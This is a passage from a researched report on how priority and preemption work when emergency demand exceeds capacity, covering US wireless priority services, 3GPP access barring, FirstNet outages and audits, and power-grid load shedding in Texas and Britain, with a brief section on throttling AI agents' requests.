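The FCC's earlier mobile rules, from 2000, let carriers reorder waiting calls but did not mention calls in progress. The government's telecommunications agency, acting for the Department of Homeland Security, read the omission as a ban on preemption. The FCC disagreed, but explicitly allowed preemption in 2022 to avoid confusion. Carriers may now preempt or degrade other communications in progress to make room for priority users at any of the five levels, without the consent of the person affected. Calls to 911 are exempt. The FCC first proposed allowing this only for voice calls at the top two levels, but the final rule also covers data, text and video.

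The 2022 order does not require carriers to do any of this. Carriers and the government decide by contract whether and when to use preemption, and CISA, in a description of WPS that cites the order, still rules out preempting calls in progress. The order also makes no changes to GETS, because that service runs entirely on contracts. FirstNet, the separate mobile network for first responders, has its own priority rules.

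The change for data may matter more. Homeland Security had understood the old rules to forbid priority for data and video, so the FCC expressly allowed both. It also dropped the requirement to request priority for each call, as users do by dialling *272. This change better suits devices that exchange data all day. Carriers must still keep "a reasonable amount of wireless spectrum" available to the public, but the rule sets no percentage. As of August 2026, FCC rules still let carriers choose whether to offer the mobile priority service at all.

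### How often priority calls get through

GETS aims to complete 90% of calls when call volume is eight times what the network can normally carry, according to CISA. At that load, at most 12.5% of calls could get through without priority. The table gives completion rates that GAO published in 2009.

| Event | GETS calls completed | WPS calls completed |
|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma City bombing, 1995 | 291 of 429 (68%) | Service did not exist |
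| September 11 attacks, 11–27 September 2001 | 18,117 of 19,071 (95%) | Service did not exist |
| Northeastern blackout, 2003 | 997 of 1,087 (92%) | 95 of 116 (82%) |
| Hurricane Katrina, 2005 | 27,058 of 28,556 (95%) | 3,356 of 3,784 (89%) |
| Hurricane Ike, 2008 | 17,301 of 17,525 (99%) | 6,884 of 7,231 (95%) |
| Presidential inauguration, 16–20 January 2009 | 4,005 of 4,032 (99%) | 1,050 of 1,615 (65%) |

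These are good results for networks in trouble, but all of them come from NCS, which ran the services. More recent figures also come from those running the services. CISA reports a 95% success rate for WPS, and the *GETS Fact Sheet* (2019) reports more than 95% for GETS. In 2022 the FCC declined to make carriers report performance data to Homeland Security, which already collects some. NIST's *DHS-OEC Next Generation Networks* describes a more independent check. The US standards institute built a 4G test network to examine carriers' priority designs before the government signed contracts, though a laboratory cannot reproduce the conditions of a hurricane.

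CISA states that GETS has consistently met its target in real emergencies, but the call completion rate was 68% in Oklahoma City and 89% on the day of September 11. The 95% average for the whole period is higher than the rate in the worst hours partly because it includes more than 15,000 attempts made after the third day, when congestion had probably eased.

The rates may also miss some failures. A caller with no dial tone cannot enter a PIN, so that attempt is unlikely to appear in the GETS figures. NCS counted an ordinary call as complete even if it rang unanswered or reached a busy signal. If it counted priority calls the same way, a 95% completion rate does not mean that 95% of callers spoke to someone.

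Priority helped least during Hurricanes Katrina and Rita and at the 2009 inauguration. According to NCS, most of the failures during the hurricanes came from damaged equipment, and priority cannot get a call through a flooded exchange. At the inauguration, the equipment worked, but about 2 million people had gathered in one place. Only 60% of WPS calls succeeded, although carriers had brought in extra mobile equipment. NCS had just activated about 3,700 new WPS accounts, so critical demand may have exceeded its share of the channels, but the figures do not show how many calls failed for that reason.

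### Stopping phones before they transmit

GETS and WPS act on calls that have reached the network. In a mobile network, even a request for a channel uses shared radio capacity, so thousands of phones can overload a base station with requests before it has processed any of them. Access barring, used in both 4G and 5G networks, prevents this by restricting when phones can send requests.

A 5G base station can start barring on its own, on an instruction from the operator's management system or after an overload warning from the core of the network, according to 3GPP's *23.501v20.2.0*. 3GPP is the international body that writes mobile network standards. 3GPP's *5.3.14 Unified Access Control*, a clause of the standard TS 38.331, sets out what happens next:

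1. The base station broadcasts a barring factor and a barring time for each category of request, such as voice calls or data.
2. A phone that wants to connect draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below the barring factor, the phone may transmit.
3. Otherwise the phone is barred. It draws a second random number, rand, and starts a timer called T390.
4. While the timer runs, the phone makes no ordinary requests in that category. Afterwards it can try again with a new draw.

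3GPP's *Correction on disaster roaming access barring check for emergency call* reproduces the full formula for the timer:

T390 = (0.7 + 0.6 × rand) × barring time

The wait is therefore between 70% and 130% of the barring time, and the average wait equals the barring time.

Suppose the factor is 0.25 and the barring time is 16 seconds. A phone draws 0.62, which is above 0.25, so it is not allowed to transmit. It then draws 0.40 to set its wait, which is (0.7 + 0.6 × 0.40) × 16 = 15.04 seconds. On average, a phone fails three times before it succeeds, so if it tries again each time the timer ends, its mean delay is about 48 seconds.

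If 1,000 phones try to connect at the same moment, as they might after an explosion, about 250 transmit immediately and 750 wait. Their timers end at different moments between 11.2 and 20.8 seconds later, so during that period about 78 phones a second draw again and about 20 a second transmit. The factor reduces how many phones transmit at once, and the random timer spreads out the phones that try again. With a fixed 16-second wait, all 750 would try again together. The timer doesn't spread out the first 250 phones, which still transmit at the same moment.

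Enrolled priority phones can skip the draw when the broadcast exempts them. They also declare their status when they request a connection, as 3GPP's *UAC access identity 1* specifies. Ordinary phones have no such exemption, even in an emergency. In 3GPP's *11.3.2 UAC / Access Identity 0 / 0% access probability*, a test for phones, the network sets the access probability for emergency calls to 0%, and a phone passes only if it doesn't place the call. An operator that sets this probability badly could block emergency calls from the people it means to protect.

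Barring relies on each phone following the rules. The phone determines its own category and identity under another 3GPP standard, and it draws its own random numbers. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 phones ignore the rules. At a factor of 0.25, about 238 of the other 950 transmit immediately, so the 50 noncompliant phones account for 17% of the requests. If the operator lowers the factor to 0.05, only about 48 of the compliant phones transmit immediately, and the noncompliant phones account for just over half of the requests. The advantage of ignoring the rules therefore grows as the network restricts access more tightly. A base station can refuse a request after receiving it, but by then the request has used the radio capacity that barring was supposed to save.

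### London, 7 July 2005

Britain had an older and cruder version called Access Overload Control. When an operator switched it on in an area, only phones with a specially registered SIM card could connect there. It did not use random numbers to let some of the other phones through, so they could not connect until the restriction ended.

On 7 July 2005, suicide bombers attacked three Underground trains and a bus in London, and mobile networks became badly congested. A 2006 report by the London Assembly's review committee found that the group coordinating the emergency response had decided not to switch on the system that restricts network access to registered phones. The group feared causing panic, and it was not clear that the right people were carrying registered phones. The City of London Police nevertheless asked the operator O2 to activate the system within about a kilometre of Aldgate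 station. The restriction lasted from around noon, about three hours after the explosions on the trains, until late afternoon. O2 estimated that hundreds of thousands of calls failed.

The technology worked as designed, but the list was a problem because an unregistered phone was useless on that network around Aldgate, even if its owner was a paramedic. A queue like the one in WPS gives that paramedic a better chance of getting through, because ordinary callers still get most of the channels. The control path also failed, because two bodies each believed they could decide and the operator acted on the wrong instruction.

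### When devices dial for themselves

The 71 false crash alerts from skiers' devices in Summit County exposed a problem that none of these systems addresses. Emergency numbers have to be open to everyone, so callers don't have to enter a PIN or be on a list. Networks also give these calls special treatment, such as the exemption from preemption in the 2022 rules, which protects false automated calls as much as real ones.

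Network priority would make this problem worse, because it delivers the false calls faster to dispatchers, who are the scarce resource. If staff spent three minutes on each alert, 71 alerts would take more than three and a half hours. Barring at the base station would not have helped either. The calls were too few to overload a mobile network, and a barring factor for emergency calls would also have blocked calls from injured skiers.

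False alarms have to be reduced in the device, before it places a call. The maker can require stronger evidence of a crash or give the owner longer to cancel. A longer countdown delays help for someone who is unconscious, so the maker has to weigh that delay against the delay false alarms cause for others waiting for the same dispatcher. Dispatchers cannot make that choice, though they bear much of the resulting burden.

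### Applying this to AI agents

Throttling at the source suits agents. In the earlier example, a hundred agents that each retried every ten seconds sent 600 requests a minute to a server that could complete 10. If the server published a barring factor of 0.1 and an average wait of 64 seconds, and every agent waited after each draw, the agents would make about 94 draws a minute and send about 9.4 requests, just within capacity. The admission controller would no longer have to read and reject hundreds of messages a minute.

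Ordinary code, rather than the language model, should make the random draw, because some models in the server experiments used random numbers poorly. A few lines of code would apply the same rule every time, regardless of the agent's goal.

The weak point of throttling agents at the source is that it depends on compliance. Phone makers build barring into their products and can test it against a common standard, but anyone can write an agent, and its owner gains if it skips the wait. Source throttling can therefore reduce load from agents that comply, but a server still needs its own limits for the rest.

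Priority for agents can also be restricted to a small authenticated class, but the limit has to apply to requests per credential as well as to the number of credentials. GETS can count people because a person with a card makes one call at a time. A hospital's agent with a single credential could send a thousand authorised requests a minute and crowd out every other critical user. The GETS fraud check, which flags one PIN in use from several phones, already monitors how each credential is used, although a hospital might have good reason to run several agents at once.

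GETS lets every call through when its PIN check stops working, and that rule would need to change too. It is tolerable when each impostor has to dial by hand, but agents that retry constantly could discover the outage within seconds. An operator could instead admit a fixed number of unchecked requests per minute until the check works again.

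## Preemption on first responders' mobile networks

In early 2008 the FCC auctioned mobile spectrum in the 700 MHz band, where signals travel far and pass through walls well. The buyer of one nationwide licence, the D Block, would have to build a single network for paying customers and emergency services. During emergencies, it would have to give the emergency services priority, even on its own frequencies. The reserve price was $1.33 billion, but the only bid, from the chip maker Qualcomm, was $472 million. The licence went unsold, although the auction raised about $19 billion in total.

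The auction's winner would have had to settle the details with a public safety body afterward, including what counted as an emergency. Bidders therefore could not tell whether they might have to give up capacity for a few hours a year, which would still let them sell a reliable service, or every week, which would leave them much less to sell. They also faced a penalty if the talks failed and a costly duty to cover almost the whole population. The FCC's inspector general later concluded that such risks together had kept bidders away, so uncertainty about preemption was only part of the problem.

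Congress tried another approach in 2012, described in the Congressional Research Service's *First Responder Network (FirstNet) Authority* (2026). It created the FirstNet Authority, a government body, and gave it the D Block, neighbouring public safety frequencies and $7 billion. In 2017 the Authority awarded AT&T a 25-year, $6.5 billion contract to build and run the network, known as FirstNet. AT&T may also sell capacity on these frequencies to ordinary customers, who must give way to responders. The government therefore paid a company to accept preemption, whereas the winner of the D Block auction would have had to pay the government. Even so, AT&T was the only competitive bidder. Responders also have priority and preemption on AT&T's commercial frequencies, according to a company statement in Urgent Communications' *IG expresses concern about NPSBN Band 14 coverage*.

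### Preemption in a full cell

When a phone connects, the network's core (the central computers that check subscriptions and route traffic) looks up the subscriber and sends the base station three values for each connection. 3GPP's standards define them:

- a priority level from 1, the highest, to 15
- a flag for whether the connection may displace others
- a flag for whether others may displace it

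Suppose a cell can carry 10 megabits a second and is full. This example uses invented values because each operator chooses its own.

| Connection | Megabits a second | Priority level | May displace others | Others may displace it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paramedic's link to a hospital | 2 | 2 | Yes | No |
| Calls to 911 | 1 | 4 | No | No |
| Power company's repair crew | 3 | 6 | No | Yes |
| Shopper's video call | 2 | 10 | No | Yes |
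| Delivery robot's camera | 2 | 12 | No | Yes |

A firefighter now requests a video link that needs 3 megabits per second. The link has priority level 3 and may displace other connections, but they may not displace it.

1. The base station finds no free capacity.
2. It checks the firefighter's first flag, which allows displacement.
3. It looks for connections that rank below level 3 and that others may displace. The repair crew, the shopper and the robot qualify. The 911 calls also rank below the firefighter, but their second flag protects them.
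4. It starts with the lowest rank. Ending the robot's connection frees 2 megabits, which is too little, so it also ends the shopper's call and frees 2 more.
5. It admits the firefighter, which leaves 1 megabit free.

A second firefighter with the same needs would displace the repair crew. A third would get nothing, because only 1 megabit would be free and every remaining connection is protected from preemption. Preemption cannot help once critical demand exceeds capacity.

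These values determine only who gets and keeps a connection. A separate scheduling priority sets whose data goes first once users are connected, so the base station can often slow ordinary web traffic without disconnecting anyone.

Preemption of this kind suits AI agents better than access barring because it does not depend on the device following rules. The operator sets the robot's priority, and the base station can end the robot's connection regardless of its goal. If the robot reconnects, it gets the same low priority again. Its maker still has to make sure it can stop safely when the connection drops.

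However, the base station depends on the core to tell it who is a firefighter.

### The outage of 22 February 2024

According to the FCC's *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024), an AT&T employee added misconfigured equipment to the network during routine maintenance at 2:42 a.m. Central time. The error spread, and three minutes later an automatic safeguard disconnected every device. The outage blocked more than 92 million calls, including over 25,000 to 911. FirstNet phones also lost service, and some WPS calls probably failed.

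Preemption was useless in the February 2024 outage, because a responder can take capacity from ordinary users only when the network is serving them. FirstNet was supposed to be protected from such a failure. The FirstNet Authority had told Congress that FirstNet had its own core, which handled responders' traffic separately from AT&T's commercial network. In *February 2024 FirstNet Authority's Nationwide Public Safety Broadband Network Outage* (2024), the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General questioned whether every part of that core was really independent, because a mistake in expanding AT&T's network had brought FirstNet down. The FCC mentions dedicated FirstNet equipment "connected to AT&T Mobility's network", and such equipment offers little protection if it has to reach users through a part of that network that can fail.

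Priority did help with the recovery. AT&T took nearly two hours to undo the change and then restored FirstNet before other services. FirstNet's infrastructure was working again by 5:00 a.m., 2 hours and 15 minutes after the outage began. Most other customers were back by early morning, but full recovery took at least 12 hours because the repair set off synchronised demand, with so many phones trying to re-register at once that they overwhelmed the registration systems.

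The FirstNet contract requires service to be available 99.99% of the time, which allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year. This outage lasted more than two and a half times that long.

AT&T began notifying FirstNet customers at 5:53 a.m., almost an hour after service had returned. The auditors interviewed ten public safety agencies, nine of which had heard nothing from AT&T or the Authority when the outage occurred. The outage came at a quiet time for most of them. One large sheriff's department was hardly affected because the routers in its vehicles switched to a second carrier. A police department that had to use landlines and officers' own phones told the auditors it would struggle to afford a backup carrier.

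The Authority and its parent agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), objected that ten agencies was a small sample and that the auditors had not shown a risk to public safety. They did not respond to the doubts about the separate core. The sample is too small to measure the harm, but the outage was nationwide. Joe Wassel, the Authority's chief executive at the time, conceded in *FirstNet Authority Update on Network Outage Task Force* that the network "did not perform up to public safety's standards that day". The task force he set up recommended closer coordination with AT&T over maintenance and faster alerts to users.

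### Maui, August 2023

Six months earlier, wildfires on the Hawaiian island of Maui burned the leased fibre-optic cables that connected FirstNet cell sites to the network's core. Nine of the more than 30 FirstNet sites in the region went out of service on the evening of 8 August, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Nationwide Public Safety Broadband Network Was Not Always Available to First Responders* (2024). AT&T took up to 11 days to restore them, using temporary links. Responders used their older two-way radio system, which kept working because its sites were connected by microwave links instead of cables.

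AT&T kept a mobile cell site on Maui that could connect by satellite. About three hours after the network failed, responders asked the company to switch it on so that residents could call 911. AT&T refused because the unit was for responders only. Technicians then had to fly in from another island to start it, and it went on air two days after the failure. Three more units came by barge and took six to seven days. The contract gave AT&T 14 hours to get a unit working after an emergency request.

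Once the first unit was running, AT&T also opened it to the public, until congestion made it unusable for responders and they asked for the public to be taken off it. This is surprising because preemption is meant to keep the network usable for responders during congestion. The auditors do not give a technical reason, but two explanations are plausible. The unit's satellite link may have filled up even though the base station was giving responders radio capacity. Or the network may have treated many responders as ordinary customers, because few local agencies subscribed to FirstNet. *Deadline looms for post-9/11 FirstNet reauthorization* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that Maui's fire chief said his department was not using FirstNet devices at the time. The department had considered subscribing earlier but found the infrastructure inadequate. It is now adopting the devices.

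AT&T's records made its response look better than it was. Staff downgraded 14 equipment requests from "emergent" to "urgent", which removed them from a 14-hour target that none of them would have met. In a comment about backdating a request, one employee wrote, "I need to pad my stats". The Authority disputed that AT&T had altered the report, but the auditors found the Authority's evidence inadequate. The Authority rejected AT&T's resubmitted version in March 2024.

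NTIA agreed to all 11 of the auditors' recommendations, with reservations. It would not withdraw the Authority's approval of AT&T's disaster recovery plan, which grouped Hawaii with the continental United States, 2,400 miles away. It also relayed the Authority's position that the existing sites met the contract's requirements for withstanding disasters.

### An average that can hide an outage

Measuring availability against the 99.99% target should have exposed such failures, but the 2017 contract left the method of measurement "to be determined", and the Authority and AT&T took four years to settle on one. Devices called probes, placed around the country, try to connect at regular intervals, and availability is the share of attempts that succeed. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of FirstNet Authority's Oversight of Service Availability* (2026) found that the probes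 tested only a fraction of the cell sites.

Hawaii's availability report did not show the Maui outage, because the probes on Oahu tested only the service around them. In March 2023 the Authority learned from people at a conference about widespread outages in Florida, North Carolina and Tennessee that did not appear in the probe data. Some probes reported 100% availability for the period of the February 2024 outage because they were malfunctioning. The Authority had never tested the probes or confirmed that they existed.

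More probes would help, but a national average would still be the wrong test. Suppose the network had 10,000 sites and nine of them were down for 11 days. Average availability for the year would fall by (9/10,000) × (11/365), or about 0.003%, and the contract allows 0.01%. Even with perfect measurement, AT&T could therefore meet its target while responders in a burning town had no service. A useful guarantee would also limit how long any one place can go without service.

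The Authority replied that a deficient report does not mean a deficient network, and that the available data as a whole did not support the auditors' conclusion. NTIA called some of the outage scenarios speculative but accepted all four recommendations. The Authority has a point, but deficient reports cannot show that service was good either. Even by the probes' count, AT&T missed the target at times between October 2020 and November 2022. The Authority did not issue formal notices until March 2023 and treated the shortfalls as minor. It has never used a contract clause that allows damages of up to $238,233 a day, and it says the clause does not apply to quality of service.

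### Who counts as a first responder

GETS, the priority service for landlines, had trouble enrolling enough critical users, but FirstNet has a stronger incentive to enrol too many. AT&T and a verification service it hires decide who is eligible. Under its contract, AT&T is also paid for reaching targets for connected devices and can be charged up to $3 billion for missing them. By September 2024, the network had almost 6 million connected devices.

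AT&T's policy also extends well beyond police, fire and ambulance services to organisations that support them, including broadcasters, schools and transport companies, and to connected devices and alarms. The Congressional Research Service notes that two associations of sheriffs and police chiefs asked the Authority what share of users were not first responders, while an association of trucking companies supported wider access so that its members could reach drivers after a disaster. Both positions are reasonable. A truck carrying fuel to a hospital may be critical, but every group the policy covers competes with the others when a cell is full.

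The list of eligible users is poorly maintained. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of FirstNet Authority's Oversight of User Eligibility* (2026) found about 96,000 AT&T records from October 2024 in which the name of the user's agency was missing, wrong or not clearly related to public safety. One listed agency appeared to be a church. The Authority had begun its own check of 143 users but had not finished after seven months. It initially looked for supporting documents for 19 of them and found none for nine, in some cases because the verification service had approved the user instantly from a database. An emergency medical technician whose credentials expired in 2022 still counted as eligible two years later.

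The technician's case shows how a list becomes outdated even if every original decision was right. People change jobs and their certificates lapse, but they keep their priority until somebody removes it. Mistakes can accumulate unnoticed because they have no effect while the network has spare capacity. Suppose the shopper in the full cell had wrongly received the same values as a firefighter. The base station could not have ended the shopper's video call, so it would have cut off the power company's repair crew to make room for the real firefighter.

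Nobody knows how many ineligible people are on FirstNet. In the one confirmed case, AT&T reported in April 2022 that a reseller had been enrolling ineligible users, and it later disconnected the devices involved. NTIA argued that bad agency names alone were unlikely to let anyone in, because individuals have to prove their eligibility with a document such as an identity badge or a payslip. It saw "scant evidence" that AT&T's device numbers were inflated. The auditors answered that nobody could call the risk low without checking. They had asked for the documents of 20 users, but AT&T and the Authority's lawyers advised against letting the auditors attend the meeting where staff would view the records. The Authority said that its contract, which protects personal data, gave it no power to grant access on its own.

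NTIA accepted all 11 recommendations, including continual checks of eligibility. It reports that the Authority now reviews more user records in person and requires AT&T to correct missing names. A stricter remedy would be to end each user's priority on a fixed date unless their agency renews it. People who have left, unused devices, and AI agents whose task is over would then lose priority. But a responder whose agency forgot to renew might only learn that their priority had lapsed during an emergency, so the system would have to send warnings well before the date.

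### The deadline in February 2027

The Authority's legal mandate expires on 22 February 2027, and its licence for the frequencies ends with it. AT&T's contract runs until 2042, so the network would not immediately shut down, but the law names nobody to take over its supervision, according to the Congressional Research Service.

In April 2026 the House of Representatives passed the *First Responder Network Authority Reauthorization Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which would extend the mandate until 30 September 2037. The bill has sections on outage notices and disaster recovery plans. It would also require NTIA's approval for most of the Authority's decisions, partly in response to the audits. The Fraternal Order of Police, a large police union, opposes taking power away from a board that includes first responders. Mollenkamp reported that, as of 12 November 2026, the Senate had neither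 taken up the bill nor introduced its own, though the senator leading the work called it a top priority.

Better supervision might shorten outages, but responders would still depend on one operator. Verizon and T-Mobile, which sell competing priority services, argue that this dependence makes a network failure more likely. They have a commercial interest in this argument, but the example of the sheriff's department with two carriers supports it. If two networks are each down 0.1% of the time (almost nine hours a year) and their failures are independent, both are down at once for only about 32 seconds a year. The overlap could be much longer if the networks share infrastructure. On Maui, a second carrier that leased the same fibre would have failed in the same fire.

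## Who loses power first when electricity runs short

Anyone can switch on a heater at any moment, and the power grid has to supply it immediately, whereas a full mobile cell can refuse a new connection and keep serving everyone else. If demand for electricity stays above supply, the imbalance affects all the generators at once and puts every user at risk, including hospitals.

Operators detect an imbalance between supply and demand by monitoring the grid's frequency. Alternating current completes 60 cycles a second (60 hertz) in North America and 50 in Europe, in step with the spinning generators. When demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. If it falls too far, power stations disconnect to protect their machinery, which deepens the shortage and can shut down the whole grid.

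Operators first call on spare generation and on customers who have agreed to be cut off in exchange for payment. If that is not enough, they can shed load automatically or manually.

### Automatic and manual cuts

A relay in a substation measures the grid's frequency and, when the frequency drops below a set value, opens a switch, typically within half a second. The table shows the steps that applied in February 2021 at ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of Texas. They come from *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint report by FERC, the US energy regulator, and NERC, which sets the grid's reliability standards.

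| Frequency falls to | Total share of demand that relays cut | At 60,000 megawatts of demand |
|---|---|---|
| 59.3 Hz | at least 5% | 3,000 MW |
| 58.9 Hz | at least 15% | 9,000 MW |
| 58.5 Hz | at least 25% | 15,000 MW |

The cuts come in steps because removing too much demand at once would push the frequency too high.

Frequency is nearly the same across a connected grid, so each relay can measure it locally and disconnect its line without an order from a control room. But a relay cannot account for who is using the line at that moment. Engineers determine who can lose power years earlier, when they decide which lines get relays.

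Manual shedding suits a slower decline. ERCOT tells local utilities how many megawatts to cut, and the utilities choose which lines to switch off. They are supposed to rotate the outages among groups of customers and spare lines that serve critical users. In Texas, critical users include hospitals, police and fire stations, water plants and homes with life-sustaining equipment.

### Why whole neighbourhoods go dark

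Utilities usually make both kinds of cut at the head of a feeder, the local line that carries power from a substation to hundreds or thousands of customers. One switch there can disconnect several megawatts of demand. Cutting customers individually would take a switch at every building. Many modern meters contain such a switch, but utilities mostly use it when somebody moves out or stops paying, and sending commands to a million meters takes much longer than opening a few hundred feeder switches.

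Utilities assign priority to feeders, the lines that each supply many customers, rather than to individual customers. A car wash on the same feeder as a hospital keeps its power, while a clinic that nobody has registered as critical loses power with the rest of its street. Protecting a feeder also means that the other feeders must take more of the cuts.

Suppose a utility has 100 feeders with equal demand and must keep 20 of them off at any time. It keeps 25 on so that automatic relays can disconnect them if the frequency suddenly drops. The other 75 are either protected from cuts or switched off in rotation.

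| Protected feeders | Feeders that take turns | Hours without power per day |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 60 | 8 |
| 35 | 40 | 12 |
| 50 | 25 | 19 |
| 55 | 20 | 24 |

In the last row, rotation has stopped. The same 20 feeders stay dark until the shortage ends, although the utility is cutting no more power than in the first row.

Manual power cuts in Texas on 15 and 16 February 2021 amounted to between 14% and 28% of ERCOT's peak demand, according to FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations*. Utilities had trouble rotating cuts that large and resorted to cutting feeders reserved for automatic relays, which left less demand for the relays to cut. *The Timeline and Events of the February 2021 Texas Electric Grid Blackouts* (King, Rhodes and colleagues, 2021) describes how what should have been rolling blackouts became outages lasting days.

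### Texas, February 2021

The shortage began with extreme cold, which froze equipment at power stations and gas wells while millions of people turned up their heating. Shortly after midnight on 15 February, generators were failing faster than ERCOT could replace them. Paid volunteers reduced their demand, but the frequency kept falling. FERC and NERC's account of the next 40 minutes gives these figures:

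| Time | Frequency | Total manual cuts ordered |
|---|---|---|
| 1:20 a.m. | 59.944 Hz | 1,000 MW |
| 1:45 a.m. | 59.820 Hz | 2,000 MW |
| 1:50 a.m. | 59.496 Hz | 5,000 MW |
| 1:55 a.m. | 59.306 Hz | 8,500 MW |
| 2:00 a.m. | recovering | 10,500 MW |

The frequency was back above 60 Hz at 2:02 a.m.

The automatic relays cut very little demand, because the frequency fell only to 59.304 Hz, just above their first step. Only about 276 megawatts tripped, on relays set very close to that value. But power stations could disconnect if the frequency stayed at or below 59.4 Hz for nine minutes, and it stayed below that level for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. Within another five minutes at that level, about 17,000 megawatts of generation would have disconnected. The relays could then have cut about 25% of the remaining demand, or roughly 15,400 megawatts, which would not have made up for the loss.

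Between 59.3 and 59.4 Hz, the grid could fail before its automatic protection started. Preventing this depended on operators reading the situation correctly and ordering large enough power cuts within minutes, which they did. To close this gap, FERC recommended coordinating the relay settings with the generators' time limits.

The shortage continued after the grid was saved. More generators failed during the day, and by 7 p.m. the cuts had reached 20,000 megawatts. ERCOT did not order the last of the power restored until late on 17 February. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power at some point, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, most from causes connected to the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

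The neighbouring grid operators faced the same storm but cut much less power, and only for a few hours. They could import nearly 13,000 megawatts from regions further east, while ERCOT's links to other grids could carry little more than 1,000 megawatts.

Even a correct priority list could not protect every facility on it. After the city of Denton lost its gas supply, it had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations. A list with only one priority level does not show which of them to cut first.

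### Cutting off the power plants' fuel

Many Texas power plants burn gas, and many of the wells, processing plants and compressors that supply the gas run on electricity. Most of the gas production and processing facilities that FERC and NERC surveyed were not registered as critical or otherwise protected from manual power cuts. So when utilities switched off feeders to save the grid, they also cut off part of the power plants' fuel supply.

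To register a site as critical, a gas company had to notify its local utility. The state's application form said it did not apply to "field services", which may have discouraged producers from applying. ERCOT did not choose the feeders and did not anticipate the problem. Some gas sites had also volunteered to lose power. King and colleagues found 67 electricity meters in the power plants' fuel supply chain that were also enrolled in ERCOT's emergency programme to reduce demand. At least five belonged to sites that later registered as critical.

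A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that each megawatt of cuts removes 0.3 megawatts of generation by interrupting the gas supply. This rate is invented for illustration. The grid is short by 1,000 megawatts, so the operator cuts 1,000. That costs 300 megawatts of generation, so the operator cuts 300 more, which costs another 90, and so on. If C is the total cut, the shortage ends when

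C − 0.3C = 1,000

so C = 1,000/0.7, or about 1,430 megawatts. The extra 430 megawatts of cuts only replace generation that the cuts themselves destroyed.

The total the operator must cut rises steeply with the rate, from 2,000 megawatts at 0.5 to 5,000 at 0.8. At 1 or above, no amount of cutting closes the gap. The loop is hard to notice as it happens, because gas already in pipelines and storage can keep a power plant running for some time after a well stops.

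Nobody knows what share of Texas gas sites lost power because utilities cut them off. Ice was also bringing down power lines, and FERC and NERC could not separate the two causes. The fuel shortage began before the first cut. Gas production started falling around 7 February because of the cold, and 60% of the gas-fired units that had fuel problems already had them by 14 February. The cuts made the shortage worse, but the deaths and damage would have been severe even if they had not.

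The gas sites are hard to identify for any priority list because a remote compressor does not look like an emergency service. It is critical only because of what depends on it. Finding such users requires tracing the supply chain of each obvious critical user, such as a hospital, back through the power plant to its fuel.

### Repairs since 2021, and two winters

In June 2021, Texas passed Senate Bill 3, which set up a committee to map the state's electricity supply chain every year and identify the critical sites. The law also requires load-shedding drills in summer and winter. A gas facility can be designated as critical only if it has prepared to operate in a weather emergency. This condition is sensible, because protecting a well that will freeze anyway removes a feeder from the rotating outages without producing any gas.

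At the federal level, standard EOP-011-4 now requires operators, when they shed load manually, to give priority to critical gas sites they have identified, according to Power Magazine's *Five Winters After Uri*. Other rules require power stations to protect their equipment against freezing, but such protection is still voluntary for gas facilities in most of North America.

The reforms have had good results so far. In January 2025, a series of winter storms knocked out up to 71,022 megawatts of generation, but no operator had to order manual cuts, according to FERC and NERC's *January 2025 Arctic Events* (2025). In 2021, a loss of 61,305 megawatts had led to 23,418 megawatts of cuts across Texas and its neighbours. This comparison makes the reforms look somewhat more effective than they were, because the 2025 figure covers a much larger area and the freezing weather in Texas was shorter.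 It lasted an average of 1.7 days in the longest of the 2025 storms, compared with 6.4 days in 2021.

The figures for Texas alone are more convincing. Generation outages there were about 8,000 to 10,000 megawatts in recent winter storms, compared with more than 30,000 in 2021, an ERCOT official said in a presentation cited by Power Magazine. Batteries, which were scarce in 2021, supplied 3,800 megawatts at peak times in January 2025, Utility Dive reported.

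Winter Storm Fern, in January 2026, was a harder test for the eastern half of the country. Grid operators declared 26 energy emergencies between 24 January and 3 February, two of them at the highest level, but shed no load. About a million people lost power, mainly because ice brought down trees and local lines. In *Testimony of James B. Robb* (2026), NERC's chief executive called the storm "a near-miss event" and warned that a larger, longer or colder one could have ended very differently. A later joint review released by FERC found no significant disruption to the gas or electricity systems. ERCOT declared no energy emergency, according to its *Winter Storm Fern* (2026).

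Texas therefore did not need to shed load in either winter, so no large emergency has tested the new list of gas sites. Even a drill that shows operators opening the right switches cannot reveal a compressor that nobody registered.

### Britain, August 2019

A sudden loss of generation tested Britain's automatic relays on 9 August 2019. Lightning struck a power line in Cambridgeshire at 4:52 p.m., and a wind farm, a gas power station and many small generators disconnected at almost the same time. The grid lost at least 2,000 megawatts of generation but had just over 1,000 megawatts of fast backup, according to the Energy Emergencies Executive Committee's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020).

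When the frequency reached 48.8 Hz, relays cut off more than a million customers in the first of nine steps. The frequency was normal again within five minutes of the lightning strike, and everyone had power back within 45 minutes. *What happened to our electricity system on Friday August 9th 2019?*, by the British energy research centre UKERC, suggests the relays could be said to have saved the grid from complete collapse.

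The cuts relieved the grid less than planned. The first step cut 931 megawatts, or 3.2% of demand, when operators expected 5%, according to Bialek (2019). The real relief may have been even smaller. Simulations indicated that about 550 megawatts of small local generation also disconnected, either because it was on the feeders that the relays cut or for a reason investigators could not identify. If all of it was on those feeders, cutting 931 megawatts of demand relieved the grid by only about 380. That would be another form of the Texas loop, with each megawatt of cuts removing about 0.6 megawatts of generation. Solar panels and other small generators make this more likely, because a feeder that once only consumed power may now also supply it.

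The relays also cut off users that most people would call critical. They included two hospitals, Newcastle airport, a water treatment works and railway signalling at two sites, according to Networks' *What can we learn from August 9th?*. Networks' *Blackout report highlights need for review of security of supply standards* reported that the grid operator called for a review of which facilities were on the relays' feeders. During an emergency, relays act too quickly for anyone to correct errors in the list of facilities they disconnect.

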